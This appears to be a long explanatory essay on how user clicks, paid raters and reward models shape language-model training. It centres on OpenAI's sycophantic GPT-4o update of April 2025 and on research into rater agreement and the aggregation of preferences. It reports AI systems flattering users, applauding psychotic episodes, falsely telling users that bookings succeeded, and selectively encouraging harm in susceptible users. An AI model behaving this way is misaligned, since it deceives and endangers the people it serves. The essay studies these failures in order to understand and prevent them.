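OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and newer data. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

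Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the clicks this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. But in its first statement about the failure, on April 29, OpenAI described thumbs feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so earlier models may have learned from clicks less directly.

The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but several were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these few testers' impressions against the good scores and launched the update because users had responded well.

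The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up clicks, which were among the things the test counted. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of their interests would probably pass.

The released model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In one experiment it applauded acute psychotic episodes, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down aren't asked to apply it.

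OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback therefore helped expose a problem that OpenAI thinks users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped cause.

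In a longer account published on May 2, OpenAI said that behavioural problems could block a launch. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, it had promised to change how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

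### What OpenAI showed about the cause

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It said each change had looked beneficial individually but "may have played a part" once combined. It believed the changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

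The Decoder reported these suspicions as facts, writing that the thumbs signal had weakened the main signal and that memory had strengthened the effect. To establish that the thumbs signal was responsible, OpenAI would have needed to train the same update without it and compare the results, but it mentions no such test in its account. The timing and direction of the change in the model's behavior make the explanation plausible, but they don't separate the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes in the update.

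Later research also makes the suspicion about memory more plausible. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) gave 14 models messages designed to get them to agree when they shouldn't. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a user's personality also raised the rate, even when the conversation came from a different user.

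Lambert thinks the thumbs reward model was easy to over-optimise, and argues that a model trained on several rewards will always pursue the simplest one. That is too strong, since the result also depends on how much weight each reward is given. He also reports that many respected people in the field believe OpenAI flattered its users deliberately. He disagrees, because the people he has spoken to who train model behaviour at the leading laboratories were not concerned with keeping users engaged.

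### How an extra reward signal can reverse a ranking

The nurse with the bakery plan could get a frank reply about the rent or a flattering one about her dream. In this hypothetical example, the primary reward signal gives the frank reply 1.0 and the flattering one 0.7, while a signal trained on clicks gives them 0.3 and 0.7. If the starting model is equally likely to write either reply and the KL penalty's β is 0.1, the ideal policy after training would behave as follows.

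| Reward used in training | Frank reply's score | Flattering reply's score | Share of frank replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 1.0 | 0.7 | 95% |
| Primary plus half the click signal | 1.15 | 1.05 | 73% |
| Primary plus the full click signal | 1.3 | 1.4 | 27% |

At full weight, the click signal makes the flattering reply score higher than the frank one, even though the primary signal hasn't changed. At half weight, the frank reply still scores higher, but the share of flattering replies rises from 5% to 27%. A developer who checked only which reply scored higher would miss that increase.

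The example also shows how changes that seem safe individually can fail together. Suppose another change to the training adds 0.2 to the flattering reply's score. That change alone leaves the frank reply ahead by 1.0 to 0.9. Adding half the click signal as well puts the flattering reply ahead by 1.25 to 1.15, and the share of frank replies falls to 27%. These numbers are invented, but something similar could have happened at OpenAI if it was right that several changes combined to make its model more flattering.

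### Why users reward flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how flattering advice affects the people who receive it. The researchers first compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. In one case described by The Decoder, someone had hung rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable", while the top-voted human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home.

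The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Some talked to a model that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and others talked to one that didn't. People who talked to the flattering model were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

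Across the experiments, people rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were about 13% more willing to return to it in the two experiments for which the paper gives a percentage. The answers that made people less likely to apologise would therefore look successful to a developer.

Cheng and colleagues asked everyone for ratings on a scale, so their results don't show how many people would have clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down unprompted. They also had no neutral condition, so part of the gap in ratings may exist because people dislike criticism rather than because they like flattery. Either reaction would mislead a developer when the criticism is deserved.

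Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce flattery, because it keeps people coming back. The GPT-4o episode is some evidence against this, since OpenAI withdrew a model that had done well with test users. But that model was an extreme case, and OpenAI withdrew it after an obvious public failure. A slightly flattering model might raise the same user metrics without provoking complaints.

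### Agreement in raters' comparisons

Paid raters can reward agreement too, so replacing clicks with ratings doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 of the comparisons Anthropic had collected to make its models more helpful. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used these descriptions to predict which answer the raters chose.

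The predictions were right about 71% of the time, roughly as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same comparisons. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of whether raters would choose it, but no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Other things being equal, raters also favoured truthful answers.

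Training on preferences therefore had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise writing that a user liked and to repeat users' mistakes. When the researchers instead used its reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier training contributed to it.

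Bhattacharjee and colleagues later examined three sets of human preferences, separating cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate from cases where it wasn't. An AI grader scored how much each answer agreed with the user. When tested on inappropriate agreement, the grader had matched the majority of human judges in 92% of cases. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

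| | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Arena's voters | Annotators in five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |
| Mistaken moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement was weak, and in all three sets people most often chose between equally agreeable answers. The differences between the groups matter more to a developer deciding whom to ask. Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own prompts, favoured agreement most when the stakes were high or their moral claims were wrong. Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured it less in those cases. The annotators, whose ratings came from a project on differences in values, slightly favoured answers that challenged mistaken moral claims.

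This is some of the best evidence that recruited raters can provide something users don't, but the groups judged different prompts and answers, which may explain part of the gap. A controlled comparison would have both the people who wrote the prompts and independent raters judge the same answers.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests why it might help to have someone other than the prompt's writer judge the answers. People may favour answers that match their own beliefs, and the person who wrote a prompt usually shares any misconception in it, while an independent rater may not. The paper did not test this conjecture.

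### When training amplifies agreement

A slight preference for agreement in the ratings doesn't always make the trained model more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues worked out when it does. Suppose a user states a false belief and a share *p* of the starting model's answers agree with it. The ideal policy, as before, weights each answer by *e* to the power *r*/β. If *m*₁ is the average weight of the agreeing answers and *m*₀ that of the correcting ones, training changes the share that agree by

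$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

If 20% of a model's answers agree with a falsehood and they have twice the average weight of the others, their share rises to 33%. If only 1% agree, it rises to about 2%. Earlier training that makes such answers rare can therefore limit the damage from biased ratings, because the reward signal has little to amplify.

The strength of raters' preferences also matters, because a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous, the agreeing answer wins 54% of all comparisons. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses log-odds, which average about −0.09 here, so the reward model scores the correcting answers slightly higher on average.

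Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that gave in to the user and 64 that didn't. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that gave in had the higher average reward. Selecting the best-scoring answer from larger and larger samples made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

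One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In theory, a penalty of the right size would stop training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model's behaviour as little as possible. But the developer needs software that reliably recognises such agreement, even when it is only implied, and training may teach the model to exploit the software's mistakes.

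There is also evidence that preference training isn't the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three families of open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning and before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

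In one case, a later training stage increased sycophancy more than preference training did. OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 82% of the time after preference training and 94% of the time after a final stage that used verifiable rewards, which are automatic checks such as whether an answer is correct. Training can therefore make a model more sycophantic even when it doesn't use people's preferences.

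AI graders can also make a model more likely to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using grading criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained on criteria that played those values down. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect.

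These findings are compatible with OpenAI's account. None of the models that Yang and colleagues tested had learned from users' clicks in a mass-market product. OpenAI suspected only that such clicks had strengthened an existing tendency, which its primary reward signal had kept under control. The evidence suggests that developers should look for sycophancy at every stage of training, but it doesn't show that clicks can safely replace judgement.

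### Models that treat susceptible users differently

User ratings have another weakness that independent raters' judgements largely avoid. The model receives information about the user, and that same user decides its reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what this could lead to. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. After each round, they trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

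The simulated users sought emotional support, political discussion, help with bookings, or advice on something harmful they were considering. When all of them rewarded bad answers, the model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged violence and drug use when users wanted approval for them. In the booking task, the booking software failed, but users couldn't see this and disliked being told, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

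The researchers then made the emotional-support test less extreme by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from their background and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of these users often implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model behaved the same way without such an obvious cue.

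Average scores would hardly reveal harmful encouragement aimed at a few susceptible users. If it raised approval among the susceptible 2% from 40% to 90%, approval across all users would rise by one percentage point, which would look like an improvement in an A/B test. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the problem either, since the model trained with 2% of users susceptible scored about the same as the original.

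Williams and colleagues also tried two safeguards. Adding safety examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not reliably. In the booking task, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather.

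The experiment shows that the training method can produce this behaviour, but not how often it would happen in a real product. The researchers used only simulated users, which they designed to reward the behaviour they were looking for. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real users give similar feedback.

A model can exploit paid raters' flaws too, and may learn to mislead them about whether an answer is correct. But it usually has no information about the particular rater who will judge an answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. Raters lose some of this protection if they chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's did in 2022, because their messages contain information about them.

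### Waiting longer or asking better questions

OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction addresses a weakness of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which is that users often give them before they see the consequences of a reply. For example, a nurse might give a thumbs-up to a reply that praises her dream, then regret that rating when the money runs out. If OpenAI asked her a year later, she could judge the reply with much more information.

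But by then, the model that advised her may have been replaced, and she may have had hundreds of other conversations. It would be hard to tell whether the bakery failed because of the advice, the rent or a new competitor. Developers would also receive fewer answers, receive them later, and hear only from people who still used the product.

Long-term satisfaction can also be misleading. People who received flattering advice in Cheng's experiments were more willing to come back, so a developer who rewarded return visits would be rewarding flattery. Someone who never apologised to a friend may still be sure months later that the chatbot was right. Cheng and colleagues recommend measuring long-term social outcomes, such as whether people repair their relationships. That would be a better measure, but companies would need to collect much more information about their users' lives.

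Optimising for later rewards might make manipulation worse. Williams and colleagues trained over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, but the training was unstable. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for learning from delayed rewards improve.

Asking users better questions would fix some problems more cheaply. A developer could ask whether the code ran or the ticket arrived instead of whether the user liked the answer. Asking about the ticket would expose a model that lied about making a booking, but not one whose advice put the user off booking, because that user never expected a ticket.

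Asking users whether an answer was honest or balanced is less promising. Participants in Cheng's experiments often described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and flattery raised their trust in the adviser's integrity in all three experiments. People can't easily report that an answer left out the other side of a quarrel if they have heard only their own side. The developer needs someone else to judge honesty and balance.

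Before adding a click signal to training, a developer could test it on pairs of frank and flattering answers, comparing the answers it scores higher with those preferred by independent raters whose guidelines, like Project Lily's, explicitly discourage sycophancy. The 2,400 comparisons priced earlier, at about $40,000, would be enough to show how often the signal and the raters disagree, so the developer doesn't need a rater for every click.

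## How reliable ratings are, and whose preferences they record

Raters can only usefully check a click signal if their own judgements are sound, but two raters who read the same pair of answers often choose differently. Suppose the nurse gets a frank reply about her bakery's rent and a gentler one that encourages her to start with a market stall. One rater prefers the gentler reply because he skimmed it and missed a mistake about the rent. Another prefers it because the guidelines discourage flattery but don't explain whether encouragement counts. A third has read everything carefully and prefers it because she believes people should take risks for work they love.

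The first rater was careless, and a more careful rater would correct the mistake. Clearer guidelines would help the second rater. The third made no mistake but values something that other people value less, so neither remedy applies. A developer will throw away a real opinion if it treats all three choices as noise, and will train its model on mistakes if it treats them all as opinions.

### Agreement rates

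The raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A separate group that OpenAI hired as a check agreed 77% of the time, even though they hadn't taken the screening test. Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement, because researchers comparing summaries in an earlier OpenAI project also agreed only 73% of the time.

Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers less often, about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues had largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with more checking. They spot-checked the workers' writing to decide which ones to keep, but didn't filter them by the quality of their choices. The loose instructions may explain the lower agreement. However, the figure is based on only about 320 comparisons, which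 gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was poor.

Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on the crowdworkers' choices. This suggests that some of the disagreement was noise, since a model trained on many people's choices averages out their individual mistakes.

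Newer datasets usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two raters agree on a share *p*ₒ of items and would agree on a share *p*ₑ by luck, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. With two equally popular options, chance agreement is 50%, so the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's raters corresponds to a kappa of 0.46.

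*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for 40,476 comparisons collected by the chip maker Nvidia. The company calculated this much higher figure after removing much of the disagreement. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale, from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction, with no option for a tie. Nvidia kept the three judgements that were closest together and dropped the pair if those were more than two points apart. It also used a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so 0.89 and 0.46 aren't strictly comparable.

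The effect of this cleaning is clearer in an earlier dataset, for which *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports the kappa at each stage. The raw judgements had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest judgements and dropping the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement raised it to 0.843. Dropping 22% of the remaining pairs, in which the judgements averaged to roughly no preference, raised it to 0.878. Together, the two steps removed about 30% of the pairs.

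Some of that increase would appear even if the ratings contained no information. If five people toss coins to choose between two answers, at least three will match, so a developer who keeps only three matching choices will record perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on a six-point scale, but a kappa calculated this way is still a poor guide to how often two new raters would agree.

Agreement can also rise when other people check the ratings. For the scores in *HelpSteer2* (2024), a related Nvidia dataset, at least two people reviewed each annotation, and kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. Kappa may have risen because the reviewers corrected real mistakes, or because they pushed raters towards a shared reading of the guidelines.

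Unfiltered agreement rates don't seem to have improved much since InstructGPT. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies to people in distress in 2025 agreed 71% to 77% of the time, though their task was harder.

### Majority votes

Whether disagreement matters depends on its cause. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, and that each rater picks it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

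$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.73 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.84$$

Each rater is therefore right about 84% of the time, which is better than the agreement rate suggests. A developer can improve on this by asking three people and taking the majority's choice. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) \approx 0.93$$

Five raters would bring this to about 97%. But if raters tend to make the same mistake, their errors aren't independent and the majority is right less often.

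Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but 84% of people prefer one answer and 16% the other. Two people picked at random will again agree 73% of the time. So you can't tell from the agreement rate whether raters disagree because some make mistakes or because a minority has different preferences. A majority vote brings the developer closer to the truth only in the first case.

The loss is greater when opinion is more evenly divided. If people split 60–40, a majority vote among three raters favours the larger group's answer 65% of the time, and a vote among 101 favours it about 98% of the time. Adding raters makes the result more certain, but the result also reflects the other 40% less often.

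Even if a developer trains on every individual choice instead of the majority vote, reinforcement learning may still suppress the minority's preference. If raters split 60–40 between two answers, the Bradley–Terry formula sets the answers' scores 0.41 apart. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, the ideal policy gives the majority's answer about 98% of the time when the KL penalty's β is 0.1, and 69% of the time when β is 0.5. The choice of β therefore affects how often the minority gets the answer it prefers, although developers don't set β with that in mind.

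Asking the same raters to judge the same responses again would help separate mistakes from opinions. Raters who make independent mistakes 16% of the time will match their own earlier choices only 73% of the time, while raters with a settled preference will nearly always repeat it. The developer has to wait long enough that raters don't remember what they chose. Even then, a rater who consistently misreads the guidelines will appear to have a settled preference.

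The developer can test the guidelines by rewriting an unclear rule and giving the same pairs to new raters. Higher agreement would suggest that the old wording caused the disagreement. But agreement can also rise because the new rule requires raters to set their own views aside. If OpenAI instructs everyone to reject the gentle reply to the nurse, agreement will rise even if half the raters privately prefer it.

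Nvidia's filters can't make these distinctions either. They drop pairs on which raters disagree widely, because Wang and colleagues reasoned that such disagreement means the task was too subjective or the raters had missed something important. This makes sense for a dataset meant to teach a reward model which computer program works, but on questions of taste or morality it removes the best evidence that people want different things.

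### Who the raters are

If raters' values affect their choices, it matters who they are. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Anthropic recruited workers in the United States through Amazon's crowdwork site MTurk, and later also through Upwork. It had tried MTurk's general and international workers, but spot checks suggested their data was considerably worse. At the stage when Anthropic chose which workers to keep, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data.

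Even a random sample of 20 people would include no one from a group that makes up 5% of the population about 36% of the time. Anthropic favoured people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model, so these 20 were far from a random sample.

Recruitment is now much broader. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions contributed to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, but suppliers still select people in ways that could affect the ratings. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a workforce of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with a second job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Applicants first take a video interview with an AI avatar that assesses their technical knowledge, pacing, enunciation and use of filler words. Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of people. A process that favours fluent, confident speakers may find good experts,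 but those experts won't necessarily share the preferences of ChatGPT's users.

Researchers have tried to collect feedback from a wider public. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. It aimed both to cover the world's regions and to match the demographics of the United Kingdom and the United States, so those two countries are over-represented. In most regions outside Europe, one or two countries supplied most of the participants, so differences between "Africa" and "Europe" in this data could largely reflect differences between particular countries.

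The follow-up, *PRISM-X* (2026), brought back 530 of the participants, of whom 42% were born in Britain or the United States. Only 47 were born in South Africa and 10 in Spain. If each participant counts once, the estimated share of the British-born group that prefers some kind of answer has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 14 for the South African group and about 30 for the Spanish group. The British and South African groups would have to differ by about 17 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Samples of this size can reveal large national differences but can't rule out smaller ones.

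Apparent differences between groups can also have causes other than values. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, people judging English conversations, science questions and computer code mostly said that one answer was clearly better, while people judging other languages more often gave ratings that averaged out to no preference. Scale AI supplied the first set of raters and a company called Translated supplied the second, and Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts. The prompts in other languages may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers. Either explanation could account for what looks like a cultural difference in how strongly people express an opinion. A cleaner comparison would give the same pairs of answers, in good translations, to people in several countries under the same instructions.

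Outsiders can't run that comparison on the data behind commercial models. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Nvidia's datasets are the largest recent ones available. For ChatGPT or Claude, the public has to rely mostly on the companies' brief descriptions of who the raters are.

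### How training combines conflicting preferences

A developer that pools its raters' choices is using a voting rule, whether or not it meant to. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identifies that rule. The paper starts from "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, including who the rater is, their mood and the instructions they were following.

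One example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US programme that helps low-income students pay for college. Most of the users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. The richer students benefit slightly, but some poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

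For example, suppose 80% of users are from high-income families. These users value grant information at 4 and other content at 5, while low-income users value them at 10 and 2. Across all users, grant information is worth 5.2 on average (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10) and other content 4.4. But other content wins 80% of the comparisons, because a slight preference counts as much as a strong one, so the reward model will score it higher.

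With more than two possible answers, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks them by their Borda count, after a voting rule of that name:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

Here *A* is the set of possible answers, |*A*| is the number of answers in it, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of comparisons in which people choose *a* over *b*. An answer's Borda count is therefore its average win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly.

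The Borda count doesn't always pick the majority's first choice. Suppose 60% of raters like a frank reply best, then a balanced one, then a flattering one. The other 40% like the balanced reply best, then the flattering one, then the frank one. The frank reply beats each of the others 60% of the time. The balanced reply beats the frank one only 40% of the time but beats the flattering one every time, so it ranks first with an average win rate of 70%.

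| Reply | Average win rate, honest raters | Average win rate if the 60% misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 60% | 60% |
| Balanced | 70% | 40% |
| Flattering | 20% | 50% |

Here the rule produces a compromise that nobody ranks last, which may be a good outcome. But the compromise wins only because the flattering reply is among the options. If the model had written only the other two replies, the frank one would have won. The ranking thus depends partly on which answers the developer happened to show people.

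The last column shows why raters might lie. If the 60% pretend to like the flattering reply more than the balanced one, the balanced reply's average falls to 40% and their favourite wins. To do this, they would need to know what other raters want and to coordinate. That seems unlikely among thousands of contractors who have never met, but it would be easier among the 20 or so people who dominated Anthropic's early data.

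Scores partly solve the problem because they can record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to people's scores by least squares, a standard statistical method, recovers each answer's average value, which would favour grant information in the example. This only works if everyone means the same thing by a 10. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on helpfulness scores and another, in the usual way, on comparisons of the same answers. The model trained on scores got 93.0 on a benchmark called RewardBench, the one trained on comparisons got 91.5, and a combination of the two got 94.1. But RewardBench labels one answer in each pair as better, so these results don't show which method is fairer to a divided population.

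Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on Anthropic's data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. For example, an answer that complies with a dangerous request might score +2 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, while a refusal scores −0.5 on both. Complying has the higher average (0 versus −0.5), but a developer who goes by each answer's worst score would choose the refusal.

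In their experiments, this kind of caution greatly reduced how often the reward model preferred answers produced by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The method can reveal when ratings of an answer differ between people or between instructions, but the developer still has to decide how to handle the disagreement. Always using the worst score would give any group that strongly dislikes an answer something close to a veto.

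### Whether preferences are the right target

All of this assumes that the aim is to satisfy people's preferences, only more fairly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject that aim in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that the field relies on three doubtful assumptions: that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that an AI system aligned with somebody's preferences will be safe and act on our values.

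They want AI systems to meet standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and they want everyone with a stake to negotiate those standards. An accountant's role is roughly comparable. If the nurse hired an accountant, she could complain that he had ignored the rent, but not that he had failed to praise her dream, because his duties don't depend on which of two letters she would enjoy reading more.

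This objection is strong against training on raw clicks but weaker against paid ratings, because a Project Lily reviewer who marks down a flattering reply is applying OpenAI's guidelines and may personally like the reply. The data that developers call preference data often already records how well an answer meets a standard. But a company wrote that standard without negotiating it with the users or the raters.

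Negotiation wouldn't end the disagreement, either. People who disagree about whether to encourage the nurse would presumably also disagree about what an assistant's role requires, and combining their views would raise the same problems of majorities, compromises and strategic voting. But the negotiators would at least face those problems openly, and could hear reasons that a choice between two answers doesn't record. For some requests, such as a poem for a friend's birthday, no professional standard settles which of two good answers is better, so what the person likes seems to be the only basis for choosing.

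Another response is to train different models for different people. OpenAI suggested in 2022 that developers could train models to represent the preferences of particular groups, and *PRISM-X* studies fine-tuning for individual users. The 40% would then not have to accept the majority's choice. But this would also bring back the problem with clicks, since a model trained on one person's approval could easily learn to flatter that person. Personalising the tone and length of answers seems much safer than personalising what the model presents as true.

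### Raters who hand the work to AI

A developer who pays for human judgement needs to know that a human supplied it. On September 22, 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using chatbots to do the work. One contractor said that people used AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using it and showed Cox what looked like a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

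By the end of June, New Scientist had reported that workers were using AI to do their work. The article, by Matthew Sparkes, described the cheating as seemingly widespread, according to *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* (2026), a blog post about AI training data. *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, in the Greek edition of HuffPost, summarizes the article more fully. A worker whom the magazine called Alice said that every company she had worked for prohibited AI use and tried to catch it, but that only careless people got caught. She blamed the cheating on low pay and projects that ended without warning. Another worker, Carol, first asked a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines because she was afraid of losing her income, and eventually put everything through one.

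The practice began soon after ChatGPT's release. In 2023, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers were using AI tools for their tasks (Bloomberg, 2023). The estimate covers only MTurk, so it can't be applied to Mercor's contractors. Most of Anthropic's early comparisons did come from MTurk, but Anthropic collected them before ChatGPT existed, so the estimate doesn't cast doubt on them. Also in 2023, the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed a Kenyan worker who was using ChatGPT to rate another chatbot's answers on seven criteria and who said he got high marks for quality.

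OpenAI's projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 contractors, have checkers who review other people's work. A document that Cox obtained tells them, "Do not use AI detection tools, or AI yourself." It calls the detectors unreliable and also forbids Grammarly and AI translation. It tells checkers to judge the overall pattern of someone's work, looking for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. It also tells them not to reveal to the person what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

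The ban on detectors is partly justified because even a fairly accurate detector can flag many honest people. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 contractors use AI, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 800 contractors who used AI and 450 who didn't, so more than a third of those flagged would be innocent. Human checkers can make the same mistake, for example with people who use a lot of dashes, and Cox doesn't report how often they do.

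Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, told him that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said that it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule. Its spokesperson called the experts' judgement "essential to the ongoing advancement of AI". Nvidia also barred raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* from using language models, but let them search the internet.

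These rules are easier to enforce for written critiques, which may contain phrases typical of a chatbot, than for scores, since a 5 out of 7 looks the same whether a person or a chatbot chose it. New Scientist's third worker, Bob, had used AI himself before he was promoted to a job that included catching others who did. His employer's software took screenshots at random moments, and they sometimes showed ChatGPT open in another tab. They would not show a rater using a chatbot on a phone.

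Checking how often raters agree won't reliably catch those who copy a chatbot's choices, and the copying may even make the ratings look better. Suppose three raters in ten copy the same chatbot, and the chatbot agrees with honest raters 73% of the time, as often as they agree with each other. Two copiers always agree, so overall agreement rises from 73% to about 75%. The ratings would seem slightly more reliable to the developer, even though three in ten would no longer be human opinions.

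A chatbot's choices aren't necessarily worse than a tired contractor's, but the developer paid more than $50 an hour for choices it could have bought from a chatbot for a tiny fraction of that. It also no longer knows which of its labels came from people. This matters most when a company uses human ratings to check an AI grader. If the grader matches honest raters 70% of the time, and three in ten raters secretly copy that grader, the measured match rises to 79% because the grader is partly being compared with itself.

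### Deliberately bad ratings

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or picking the worst one on purpose. The contractor wasn't sure this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too, but said "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse," according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

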